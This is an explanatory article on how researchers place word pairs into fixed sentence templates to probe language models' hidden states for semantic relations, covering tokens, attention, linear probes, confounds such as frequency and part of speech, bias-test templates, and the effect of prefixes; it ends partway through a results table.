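# Sentence templates for probing language models: putting word pairs into fixed sentences

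## Why word pairs are put into sentences before a model is probed

A sentence template is a fixed sentence with empty slots that researchers fill with the words they want to study. In research on language models, the programs that predict text and underlie chatbots, templates help test whether a model represents the relation between two words, for example that a dog is a kind of animal or that happy is the opposite of sad. The researcher puts each pair of words into the same short sentence, runs the model on it, and records the numbers the model computes while processing it. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the relation from those numbers. If the probe does well on pairs that were not in its training data, the numbers contain information that correlates with the relation. Whether that information is the relation itself or only something that tends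 to accompany it depends a good deal on the sentences used.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and much probing research still uses, has a list of 30,000 tokens, according to *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026). A common word such as "dog" is usually one token, while a rarer word may take two or three.

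The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The original BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. At one token per word, the sentence "Consider dog and animal together" therefore yields 5 × 12 = 60 hidden states, not counting those for the markers that BERT adds at both ends.

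Inside each layer, a step named attention moves information between tokens. For token i, the model computes a score s(i, j) for each token j that it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the tokens' content in proportion to the weights:

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j)

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)), where s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The model computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens' current vectors, using matrices learned in training, and d is the length of k. Models differ in which tokens the sum includes. A causal model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token zero weight, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A bidirectional model, such as BERT, keeps all the scores, so each token can draw on the whole sentence. In a causal model, the hidden state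 at dog is the same in "Consider dog and animal together" as in "Consider dog and table together", because the second noun comes after dog, but in a bidirectional model the two hidden states can differ.

Attention is also why a researcher cannot simply look up the vector for "dog". Older methods such as word2vec learned one vector per word, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, but a transformer (the type of network all these models use) produces a different vector for the same word in each context. The researcher therefore has to choose a context. Even the two words alone, "dog animal", are a context, and an odd one for a model that learned from running text.

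### The linear probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into a probability. For a hidden state h and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the second word names a category to which the first belongs, the formula is

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A sum w · h + b of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels come out as probable as possible, and leaves the language model untouched. With several relations to tell apart, each relation r gets its own weights, and the probabilities compete:

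P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

In *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods that look for linguistic information inside models, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) call linear probes the dominant such method. These probes are deliberately simple because a large classifier might work out the relation from the identities of the two words, and its success would then tell us little about the model. A linear probe can only add up information that is already in the model in a fairly accessible form, although it can still add up the wrong information.

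### Two corpus sentences and one template

Probing starts with a list of labelled word pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) takes its pairs from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. It uses 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and another 1,000 pairs of unrelated words. One of its examples is dog/animal, a hypernym pair, in which the second word is more general. Happy/sad is an antonym pair, and dog/table is an unrelated pair.

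Suppose that a researcher looks for sentences containing these pairs in a corpus, a large collection of real text, and finds the following:

- The dog is the animal that most visitors to the shelter ask about first.
- Get that dog off the table!

The first sentence is a fourteen-word statement about an animal shelter, with a relative clause, and the second is a six-word command given at home. The phrase "is the animal" in the first also comes close to a definition. These differences would not matter if they were spread evenly over the classes, but there is no reason to expect that. Writers who mention a thing and its category in one sentence are often defining or classifying, and they use phrases like "is a kind of" and "and other". A probe can therefore separate hypernym pairs from unrelated pairs by detecting those phrases, or just longer sentences, without any information about dogs or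 animals.

This has happened with real datasets. SICK is a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) cites a finding that the presence of a negation alone identifies 86.4% of SICK's contradictions. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) discusses an earlier study that tested probes on a two-way question about the order of words in a sentence. One of the representations in that study was a plain average of word vectors, which cannot preserve order. The probe still reached 70% accuracy on it, presumably because English words have habitual orders that the probe could exploit.

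A template removes this kind of cue by giving every pair the same surroundings:

- Consider dog and animal together.
- Consider happy and sad together.
- Consider dog and table together.

The text around the two words has up to three parts. The prefix comes before the first word, the infix stands between the words, and the suffix follows the second word. Here are the three templates that Diera and Scherp used, taken apart in this way, with A and B for the two slots:

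| Template | Prefix | Infix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider A and B together | Consider | and | together |
| The word A relates to B | The word | relates to | (none) |
| A and B are connected | (none) | and | are connected |

A model's hidden state at a given place in the sentence is a function of the template T and the two words, so h = f(T, A, B). If T is the same for every pair, two hidden states can differ only because A or B differs. A probe cannot use the number of words around the pair, the topic or the sentence structure, because these no longer vary.

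Even though all pairs share T, it still affects every hidden state and may suit some pairs better than others. For example, "together" is perhaps more natural for "happy" and "sad" than for "dog" and "table". Fixed phrases have a similar effect in hearing tests. In a 1981 experiment that *Emotional tones of voice affect the acoustics and perception of Mandarin tones* cites, listeners in a noisy condition identified words 10% more accurately inside a carrier phrase than in isolation, although the phrase was the same for every word. The prefix, infix and suffix therefore each need careful wording.

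### What a template cannot hold fixed

A and B have to change from pair to pair, and so do the properties of the words, most obviously their frequency. Category names such as "animal" tend to be common, while a word drawn at random from a dictionary is often rare, so a probe may be able to sort pairs by frequency alone.

Experiments with human speakers and readers also face this problem. Celata and Rossi (2026), in *Morphology beyond the morpheme*, studied how German speakers pronounce the same final consonants in simple words like *Obst* (fruit) and in verb forms like *tobst* (you rage). They put every word into the same carrier sentences, but the simple words were more frequent than the verb forms, so they had to account for frequency separately in their statistics.

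Matching the words in advance is better, but harder than it sounds. *Word frequency modulates the use of initial and final morpheme positional probabilities* (Song and Zhang, 2026), an eye-tracking study of Chinese reading, placed its target words in controlled sentences and found no significant difference between conditions in word frequency or number of pen strokes. But among the common words, with ten per condition, mean frequency still ranged from about 17 in one condition to about 394 in another. With so few words, and frequencies that vary so much, a significance test can miss a very large gap. Anyone judging a probing study therefore needs the averages as well as the test result.

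Part of speech can also reveal the relation between two words. Diera and Scherp kept WordNet's proportions of 66% nouns, 23% verbs and 11% adjectives in their dataset. This is sensible for the dataset as a whole, but it cannot balance parts of speech across individual relations, because WordNet gives hypernyms only to nouns and verbs. A probe can therefore rule out hypernymy for happy/sad just by detecting that the words are adjectives.

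Spelling can also reveal a relation. Many antonyms are formed by adding a negative prefix, as in happy and unhappy, so the prefix and shared letters indicate the label. Diera and Scherp keep only lowercase alphabetic words of more than two letters, with no hyphens or underscores. This excludes items such as abbreviations and compounds, but not pairs like happy/unhappy.

The number of tokens is harder for the person writing the template to see. "Consider beagle and dog together" has as many words as "Consider cat and dog together", but if the model splits beagle in two, everything after it moves one place to the right. BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, so the shift can affect the hidden states. It also means that "the third token" is no longer the same part of the sentence in every item. Arora and colleagues, whose templates have slots for phrases of varying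 length, deal with this by taking the hidden state at the last token of each part of the template. This lets them compare the same parts across items, although the shift in position remains.

A probe can also rely on the identity of individual words. If "animal" is the second word in dozens of hypernym pairs and in no other kind of pair, the probe can learn to label every pair ending in "animal" as a hypernym pair, without using the first word. No choice of sentence prevents this, so a separate control is needed.

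### Where the method comes from

Phoneticians and psycholinguists used templates first, and called them carrier sentences. A glossary entry, *Carrier sentence*, gives the example "I said X two times" and lists among the aims keeping emphasis on the target word consistent and avoiding the sing-song intonation of list reading. Celata and Rossi used "Ich habe X gesagt" (I said X) for such reasons, and also because a short question-and-answer exchange makes speakers attend to a word's meaning, which a bare list might not. Psychologists have also long put word pairs into sentences. In the category verification task that Gruenenfelder (2020) used in *The Representation of Coordinate Relations in Lexical Semantic Memory*, people judge as fast as they can whether sentences of the form "A *subject* is a *predicate*" are true. The false sentences include unrelated pairs (pea and furniture) and reversed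 ones (vegetable and pea). Early work on probing also used controlled sentences. In 2016, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors encoded whether a school was doing something or having something done to it. They trained logistic regressions on 1,000 sentences containing the word "school" and tested them on 500 more. Probes on two kinds of averaged word vectors performed at chance, about 48%, while a probe on vectors from a model sensitive to word order reached 91%. For their 2018 study, Ettinger and colleagues built a program that generated thousands of labelled sentences from structural templates and a vocabulary of only 14 nouns and verbs. They credited psycholinguistics and cognitive neuroscience for the idea of such strict controls.

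Their generator varied the grammar on purpose, however, so that no single surface pattern would go with the label. For example, "the professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" differ in grammar but describe the same event. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) avoided uniform templates for a similar reason in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They gave a model further training on sentences with a particular structure and measured how much better it then predicted new sentences with that structure. If the third word was always "that", the model might have learned only to predict "that" in third position, so they added optional adjectives and adverbs and mixed singular and plural nouns.

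Varying the sentence and holding it fixed both serve to keep accidental patterns in the sentence from affecting the result. Researchers studying the structure or meaning of whole sentences had to vary the sentence, so they needed to break up accidental patterns within it. Researchers studying word pairs can keep the rest of the sentence fixed, but their result may then hold only for that sentence. Using several templates or natural contexts can restore some generality.

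### Probing and filling in blanks

Another line of research, easily confused with this one, also puts words into templates. The researcher gives the model a sentence such as "A dog is a kind of ___" and checks which words it gives a high probability in the gap. BERT was trained largely by predicting missing words, a task that Jurafsky and Martin trace to the cloze tests of the 1950s. A causal model can do the same if the gap comes at the end. Other studies, such as that of Prasad and colleagues, measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word.

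These methods need no probe, but their templates must leave one word blank and express the relation, because the model has no other information about which relation is meant. A template for probing contains both words and should not express the relation between them.

The two tests also support different conclusions, so a good score on one can't replace the other. Filling a blank tests what the model puts out, which can understate what it represents. If the expected answer is "animal", a model that prefers "pet" or "mammal" is marked wrong, though both are reasonable. A probe tests whether the relation can be predicted from the model's hidden states, but not whether the model uses that information. Diera and Scherp write that their own probes "reveal correlations rather than true causality".

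The terms don't reliably distinguish the two methods. Some authors use "probing" to mean fill-in-the-blank tests, and Diera and Scherp call their templates "prompts". A reader can tell the methods apart by checking a paper's methods section for a classifier trained on hidden states.

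## Writing a template: neutral wording, grammar and tokens

A neutral template puts two words in a sentence without saying how they are related. "The word dog relates to animal" is neutral, while "A dog is a kind of animal" states the relation. Anyone writing a template should decide whether it will be neutral before working on the details, because a template that states the relation can ruin a probing study.

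### Stating the relation

The worst design uses a different template for each label. Suppose a researcher puts hypernym pairs into "A is a kind of B", antonym pairs into "A is the opposite of B" and unrelated pairs into "A has nothing to do with B". The sentences are true and fairly natural, but they restore the cue that made corpus sentences unsuitable, since "kind" occurs in every hypernym sentence and in no other. A probe that relies on this cue would score about as well if the researcher put dog/table and spoon/Tuesday into "A is a kind of B" and labelled them hypernyms.

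Using "A is a kind of B" for every pair removes this leak, since the wording no longer varies with the label, but the sentences then differ in truth. "A dog is a kind of animal" is true and predictable, and "A dog is a kind of table" is neither, so a probe may separate the classes by how surprising or how false the sentence is. This result is still informative, because a model needs some information about dogs to assign "table" a low probability there. But a probe that relies on falsehood cannot tell an unrelated pair from a whole and its part, since "A dog is a kind of table" and "A dog is a kind of tail" are both false.

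The best collection of different ways to state a relation comes from a fill-in-the-blank study, where the template has to state the relation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) used forty such templates on six models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained on more text) and Llama 3. The table gives two templates for each relation, with articles left out.

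| Relation | Templates | An explicit one | A less explicit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (B is more general) | 7 | A is a kind of B | A is B |
| Hyponymy (B is more specific) | 4 | the word A has a more general meaning than the word B | my favorite A is B |
| Holonymy (B is the whole) | 7 | A is a part of B | A is contained in B |
| Meronymy (B is a part) | 6 | parts of A include B | A has B |
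| Antonymy (B is the opposite) | 9 | A is the opposite of B | it is A so it is not B |
| Synonymy (B means the same) | 7 | A is also known as B | A is similar to B |

The right-hand column is the useful one for writing a neutral template. "My favorite fruit is an apple" has no word for the relation between "fruit" and "apple", yet it makes sense only if apples are fruit.

Across the forty templates, accuracy also depended heavily on wording when the model had to supply the second word itself. With "the word A has an opposite meaning of the word B", the smaller Llama model's first answer was a correct antonym for 86% of the words, compared with an average of 57% over all nine antonym templates. The smaller BERT model did best with "it is not likely to be both A and B", at 52%. The best wording for one model therefore may not suit another.

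Neutral templates can also favour a relation, though less obviously. Cao and colleagues found that all the models did best on antonyms, and suggest this is because opposites often appear together in phrases such as "ascent and descent" or "day or night". If that is right, any template that joins its words with "and" gives antonyms a more familiar setting than synonyms. A sentence with "relates to" is still a claim, true of dog and animal but doubtful for dog and table. A request such as "Consider A and B together" has the advantage that it cannot be false.

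### Making every sentence grammatical

A template that reads well with the word pair it was written for often doesn't work with other parts of speech. The next table shows a noun pair, an adjective pair and a verb pair in each of four templates, with the repair each combination needs.

| Template | dog / animal | happy / sad | walk / move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider A and B together. | Articles: Consider a dog and an animal together. | Quotation marks: Consider "happy" and "sad" together. | Quotation marks or -ing forms: Consider walking and moving together. |
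| A and B are connected. | Plurals: Dogs and animals are connected. | Quotation marks: "Happy" and "sad" are connected. | Quotation marks or -ing forms: Walking and moving are connected. |
| A is a kind of B. | One article: A dog is a kind of animal. | Different words: Happiness is a kind of sadness. | -ing forms: Walking is a kind of moving. |
| The list contains the word "A" and the word "B". | None | None | None |

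Inserting the bare words without these repairs, as in "Consider dog and animal together", makes the sentence odder for some pairs than for others. If it is more ungrammatical with adjectives than with nouns, the template makes it even easier for a probe to detect the part of speech and so rule out hypernymy. Bare verbs can also be read as nouns. "Walk" and "move" are both verbs and nouns, and English grammar leads one to expect a noun after "consider". The model may well represent a walk and a move, in which case the study no longer tests the pair that WordNet labelled.

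A template can be fitted to each word's part of speech to keep the sentence grammatical. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for a test with one word per sentence. They wrote "This is a caress" for a countable noun, "This is freedom" for an uncountable noun, "They are soft" for an adjective and "That can kill" for a verb. In a study of word relations, though, fitted templates make the wording vary with the part of speech and so, in part, with the label, which is the problem templates were meant to solve. A researcher who wants fitted templates should therefore compare relations within one part of speech, for example hypernyms with unrelated pairs among nouns only.

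Even when the answers are all nouns, the article before the blank can affect the results, because "a" and "an" depend on the sound that follows. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which BERT completed "a hammer is a ___" and "a hammer is an ___". Its top answers were "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device" for the first, and "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive" for the second. Another team had always chosen the article that fitted the expected answer, which gave part of the answer away. For example, they wrote "a moth is an ___" because the answer was "insect". Cao and colleagues instead ran both versions and added the two sets of probabilities, weighted by how often "a" and "an" occur in a large corpus of American English.

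The choice between "a" and "an" makes the fixed text vary, though it adds no information about a word the template already contains. If many hypernym pairs have "animal" or "insect" as their second word, "an" will be more common in that class. Writing "the" in both places avoids this but suggests a particular dog rather than dogs in general. Plurals avoid it too, but many nouns have no ordinary plural ("furniture", "freedom"), and models do not handle the two forms equally well. In a study that Cao and colleagues cite, BERT's accuracy at naming hypernyms was 68% for singular words and 44% for plural ones.

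The template in the last row of the table needs no repairs because it mentions the words instead of using them. The word "dog" stands for an animal in "The dog is asleep", but for itself in "The word 'dog' has three letters". A mentioned word behaves like a name, whatever its part of speech, so "happy" fits where an adjective normally would not. Diera and Scherp's template "The word A relates to B" labels A as a word, but not B.

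Mentioning a word, as in a sentence about the word "dog", may lead the model to represent spelling or dictionary facts more strongly than facts about dogs. No study settles this for probes, but the evaluation by Cao and colleagues suggests that the better form depends on the relation. For hypernyms, all six models were most accurate with a template that uses the words, such as "A is a kind of B". For antonyms and synonyms, both Llama models were most accurate with one that mentions them. Mentioning is still the safer choice for a dataset that mixes nouns, verbs and adjectives, because only that form keeps the wording the same for all of them.

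### Checking the tokens

A template that looks right on the page can still give the model its two words in different forms, most often because of spaces. GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3 use tokens that include the space before a word, so "dog" in the middle of a sentence and "dog" at the very start are different tokens with different starting vectors. "Dog" with a capital is a third token. In the template "A and B are connected", the first word therefore has no space before it and may be capitalized, while the second has a space and no capital. Putting any word before the first slot solves this. BERT's tokens do not include spaces, and its "uncased" version lowercases all text first, so you can miss the problem if you test a template only on that model.

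Quotation marks can also change how a word is tokenized. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a quoted word to the opening mark, so the word appears in its form without a leading space. That form is often rarer, and for some words it doesn't exist as a single token, so a word that is one token in plain text may become two inside quotation marks. The closing mark can also merge with a following full stop into one token. Changes that affect every word in the same way don't matter much, but splitting affects only some words.

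A short script can check that the template's tokens stay the same in every item. It runs the tokenizer on each filled sentence, removes the tokens that belong to A and B, and compares what remains. It then counts the tokens in A and in B and averages each count by relation. If the first words of hypernym pairs average 1.6 tokens and those of unrelated pairs 1.1, the probe could use token count, rather than meaning, to tell the relations apart.

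One solution is to keep only words that are single tokens. Cao and colleagues kept only nouns that were in the vocabularies of all their models, which range from 28,996 entries for BERT to 128,256 for Llama 3. They did this because a model like BERT must be given the number of blanks to fill in advance, and that number would have hinted at the answer. This reason does not apply to probes. The restriction left them with 1,340 pairs, of which only 52 were antonyms. It also favours common words, and since specific terms such as "beagle" are often rarer than general ones, it probably removes a disproportionate number of hypernym pairs. A probing study can instead keep the longer words and balance token counts across relations, as it would balance frequency.

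### How neutral a "bleached" sentence is

The fixed words in a template have meanings of their own, even when the grammar and tokens are right. Researchers studying social bias have been trying the longest to write sentences that add almost no meaning. May and colleagues used what they called "semantically bleached" templates, short sentences such as "This is ___" and "___ is here" whose fixed words only point to something. They wanted to measure what a model associates with a name or noun, rather than with the contexts in which that word usually appears.

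Their Sentence Encoder Association Test extends an older test for single word vectors. Take two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, P and Q, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Put each word into the templates and let the model turn each sentence into a vector. For a target sentence w, compute

s(w) = mean of cos(w, p) over P − mean of cos(w, q) over Q

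where cos, the cosine, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that flowers lie closer than insects to the pleasant words.

If the templates added nothing, d should be about the same for words in sentences as for words alone. In the test with flowers and insects, a simple average of word vectors gave 1.50 for words alone and 1.56 in sentences, but d rose from 0.22 to 0.62 for BERT and from 0.20 to 0.81 for the first GPT model. The change was larger in a test with men's and women's names and words for competence. BERT's d was −0.81 for words alone, 0.39 in bleached sentences and 1.17 in sentences that said each person was an engineer, so the direction of the supposed bias reversed. These last figures are unreliable because the test used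 only eight names per group and none of the three results stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

May and colleagues doubted their own templates because two tests that should have agreed gave different results for BERT. The test linking men and women to math and art had a p-value of 0.00001, while the one using science and art had a p-value of 0.14. They suggested that the templates were less neutral in meaning than they had hoped, with small differences in how common each one is and in how it combines with the inserted word. They also thought cosine might be a poor measure of similarity for these models, which would explain the odd results of some tests on bare words too. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

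Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) later isolated the effect of wording in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They took eight of the bleached sentences, a ninth with a blank in it and two deliberately loaded ones about an engineer and a nurse. They then drew twenty random subsets of ten professions from lists of stereotypically male and female jobs and computed a gender bias score for each subset under every template. The correlations between the bleached sentences were very weak, and some were negative, whereas interchangeable sentences should have ranked the subsets in much the same order. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slightly negative correlation.

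They also measured directly how far each template changes what the model expects in the slot. With P(x | T) as the probability of word x in the open slot of template T, the distance of a template Tᵢ from the reference T₁, "This is the ___", is

D(Tᵢ ‖ T₁) = Σₓ P(x | Tᵢ) · log(P(x | Tᵢ) / P(x | T₁))

This is zero if the two templates lead to identical predictions. The table gives some of their results, first over the whole vocabulary and then over only gendered words such as "woman".

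| Template | Distance, all words | Distance, gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Here is the ___ | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| That is the ___ | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The ___ is there | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The ___ is a person | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The ___ is an engineer | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills | 5.02 | 0.72 |

Bleaching is evidently a matter of degree. "The ___ is a person" barely shifts the expectations for gendered words, but it still had negative correlations with other bleached templates. A template can therefore seem neutral when tested on the model's predictions and still disturb the vectors.

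For someone who probes word pairs, the correlations somewhat overstate the problem. Random subsets from the same lists of professions probably differ little in bias, so a modest effect of wording is enough to change their order, but it might not hide a large difference such as that between antonyms and unrelated pairs. The weakest correlations also came from reading the marker that BERT adds at the start of a sentence. When Delobelle and colleagues read the hidden state of the inserted word itself, the templates agreed better. Finally, a bias score involves no training, while a probe can adjust to its template. If the wording merely adds the same vector c to every hidden state, then w · (h + c) + b = w · h + (b + w · c), and the probe can compensate by changing its constant. Wording causes problems when it affects different pairs differently, as "and" may do with antonyms.

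One way to look for that, based on the distance measure, is to compute the average surprisal of the second word for each relation in each candidate template. If changing "A and B" to "A, B" makes antonyms much less predictable but doesn't affect synonyms, the "and" was favouring antonyms. A template that passes this check may still not be neutral, as the "person" template shows, but failing it is a good reason to reword.

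### Short templates and uninformative ones

While the bias researchers tried to make their templates say as little as possible, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021) wanted the sentence to make clear that it was about a relation between words. In *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, they built RelBERT, a version of RoBERTa that turns a word pair into a single vector for its relation. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, so that pairs with the same relation end up with similar vectors.

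Ushio and colleagues wrote five templates. Three open with "Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B:" and continue with "A is the ___ of B", "B is A's ___" or only the blank. The other two open with "I wasn't aware of this relationship" and add that the speaker has just read in the encyclopedia that A is the ___ of B, or that B is A's ___. All five mention a relation without naming it. They are deliberately wordier than minimal templates such as "A is the ___ of B", because earlier studies had found that language models tend to do worse on such short inputs.

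Two years later, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023) tested that reasoning in *RelBERT*. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa with five openings of decreasing length, each followed by "A is the ___ of B". They scored the resulting models on nine sets of analogy questions (which pair is related in the same way as wing and air?) and on five datasets for classifying word relations.

| Opening | Analogy questions, average accuracy (%) | Relation classification, average F1 score |
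|---|---|---|
| Today, I finally discovered the relation between A and B: | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| I discovered the relation between A and B: | 59.4 | 78.4 |
| the relation between A and B: | 58.8 | 78.3 |
| I discovered: | 61.7 | 80.2 |
| (none) | 51.7 | 77.8 |

The length of the opening makes no clear difference, and a two-word opening gives the best result. Only the bare template falls behind, by about seven points on the analogies. Ushio and colleagues then kept the longest opening but replaced "the relation" with an absurd phrase, so that the speaker had finally discovered pizza, Napoleon Bonaparte or the spaceship between A and B. Ten such phrases lowered scores by at most 2.8 points on the analogies and 1.0 on classification. They also cite a separate study in which short, uninformative templates lost very little performance after fine-tuning, and conclude that the choice of template may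 matter less than they had assumed.

Their own figures support an even more cautious reading. When they trained the longest template three times, changing only the random seed, its average scores on the analogies were 59.0, 53.8 and 53.6. That spread is larger than the whole effect of the absurd phrases and nearly large enough to explain the bare template's low score of 51.7, which comes from a single run. The evidence against very short templates is weaker than it appears in the table, but a few extra words are easy to add and still a sensible precaution.

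More importantly, fine-tuning adapts the model to the template, and Ushio and colleagues point out that this makes the exact wording matter less. A probing study leaves the model unchanged. When they tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without fine-tuning it, it solved 62.5% of a set of college-admission analogies with one phrasing of the instructions and 79.6% with another. Those figures measure answers rather than hidden states, but they are a reason not to assume that a template mentioning pizza would affect an unaltered model as little as it affected RelBERT.

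## Text before, between and after the two words

In a causal model, a word's position in a template determines which hidden states it can affect. In "Consider dog and animal together", "Consider" affects the hidden states of both nouns, but "together" affects neither because it comes after them. A researcher can work out these limits before running a model, but needs experiments to find the size of each effect, and the evidence on size is much patchier.

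### Which text reaches which hidden state

Write a filled template as P A I B S, where P, I and S are the prefix, infix and suffix. Since no layer of a causal model lets a token draw on later ones, the hidden states at the two words and at the last token of the suffix are

h(A) = f(P, A)

h(B) = f(P, A, I, B)

h(end) = f(P, A, I, B, S)

In a bidirectional model, all three depend on P, A, I, B and S. The table applies this to the example sentence.

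| Read position | Text that can affect it in a causal model | Text that can affect it in a bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix: Consider | Consider | The whole sentence |
| First word: dog | Consider dog | The whole sentence |
| Infix: and | Consider dog and | The whole sentence |
| Second word: animal | Consider dog and animal | The whole sentence |
| Suffix: together | The whole sentence | The whole sentence |

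A researcher who reads the second word's state in a causal model can therefore leave out the suffix. The only exception is a suffix that attaches to the second word, such as a plural "s", which can change that word's tokens because the tokenizer processes the whole text at once. In a causal model, the prefix tokens have the same states for every word pair, so they contain no information about the words, but mean pooling still includes them.

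A probe on the first word's state in a causal model cannot detect a relation between the two words, because the model computes that state without the second word. If such a probe still sorts the pairs better than chance, the labels must be partly predictable from the first words alone.

The table only sets limits, since a token may draw on a word without keeping much information about it. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) measured how much each token keeps. The study generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing in each task. It trained probes on one word's hidden state to predict a property of another word, such as whether the subject was singular or plural.

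With the first GPT, a causal model, the probes were at chance on every token before the word in question, as expected from the table. On the tokens after the subject, they recovered its number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing) almost perfectly, though accuracy declined slightly with distance. In BERT, the other tokens strongly encoded the subject's number, but probes recovered its gender from them only about 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Since every token in BERT can draw on the subject, the lower accuracy for gender reflects what the model retains, not a lack of access.

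### Swapping the two words

Swapping the words gives "Consider animal and dog together". In a causal model, this changes which word's state depends on the other.

| Hidden state | Text it depends on in the original order | Text it depends on after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| dog, causal model | Consider dog | Consider animal and dog |
| animal, causal model | Consider dog and animal | Consider animal |
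| Either word, bidirectional model | The whole sentence | The whole sentence, with the two words' positions exchanged |

Swapping the two words may also change the correct label. Happy/sad and sad/happy are both antonym pairs, but dog/animal is a hypernym pair and animal/dog is not. Swapping is therefore a useful test of whether a probe detects the direction of a relation, and Diera and Scherp used it this way.

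Running every pair in both orders lets a causal model compute each word's state after it has processed the other word. Ushio and colleagues did this when they classified relations, and joined the two vectors end to end. Joining is safer than averaging because the average of h(dog, animal) and h(animal, dog) is the same whichever order comes first, so a probe cannot use it to distinguish a hypernym pair from its reverse. For antonyms and synonyms, where direction does not matter, averaging loses nothing useful and halves the size of the probe.

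### The prefix

In a causal model, the prefix is the only fixed text that affects both words. In 2023, a sensible prefix seemed to hardly matter. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 models represent where places are and when events happened. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" through the models and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the hidden state at the name's last token. For 39,585 places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variance in location.

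Gurnee and Tegmark then put different text before the names. A relevant question, such as one about the place's latitude and longitude, made little or no difference to performance, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York City. Ten random tokens lowered performance by a surprising amount, more than writing the names in capitals did. Gurnee and Tegmark had reason to expect little effect from the questions, because a causal model benefits from an internal state at the name that is useful for whatever text follows. The location should therefore be available at the name whether or not a question about it comes first.

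Gurnee and Tegmark drew ten new random tokens to put before each name, so the prefix varied from item to item and added noise that no probe could learn to subtract. Their result is easy to misapply to templates, which keep the same prefix for every item. Even an odd template prefix may do less harm than the random tokens did.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, come closer to this case because their random text was fixed. They placed whole texts, including online comments, film reviews and news articles, in 25 templates. Twenty templates gave an instruction for one of four tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, and the other five consisted of random words, for example "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?:". They then probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the toxicity, sentiment or topic of each text.

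The relevant instructions had no consistent advantage. On toxic comments and film reviews, adding any text, even random words, generally improved BERT's results and always worsened GPT-2's. This may be partly because the study averaged over tokens. Its texts differed in length, so the added words made up a larger share of the average for shorter texts. In a word-pair template with constant token counts, that share is the same for every item.

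In one control experiment, they computed vectors for the comment and the instruction separately and averaged them, so the instruction could not affect the comment's tokens. With BERT's last layer, the probe's score then stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 whatever the instruction. Each instruction shifted every comment's vector by the same amount, and the probe absorbed this shift, as expected. A prefix therefore matters only if it changes the words' own states differently from item to item.

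Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured such changes most carefully, in *Character Information in Language Models*. They studied spelling, but their design also suits relations between words. They tested 16 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven tasks such as identifying a word's last letter. Each word appeared in a neutral sentence, *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and in a question, *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. They read the hidden states at the word's tokens and at the final token of the text.

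Acharya and colleagues trained logistic regression probes at 12 layers, with no word in both the training and test data. They also built a word-only baseline, which uses simple properties of the word and no hidden states. A word's length and the set of letters in it predict its last letter about 55% of the time, compared with about 15% for always guessing the most common letter. A probe accuracy of 55% would therefore not be evidence that the model represents the last letter. All scores below are differences from this baseline, so 0.314 for the last letter means an accuracy of about 86%.

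In all 16 models, the last letter was easier to predict at the word's tokens in the question than in the neutral sentence, by 0.062 on average, which at first suggested that the question changed the word's state. But the two texts also have different prefixes, so Acharya and colleagues added a third version, *In the word "cat", the last letter is*, where the model computes the word's state before the question appears. The first column of figures gives the original signal at the word's last token, and the others give the two changes in accuracy.

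| Property | Signal after *The word "* | Change with *In the word "* | Further change with the question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.434 | −0.014 | +0.007 |
| Last letter | 0.314 | +0.041 | +0.021 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.135 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| Word length | 0.003 | +0.063 | +0.089 |

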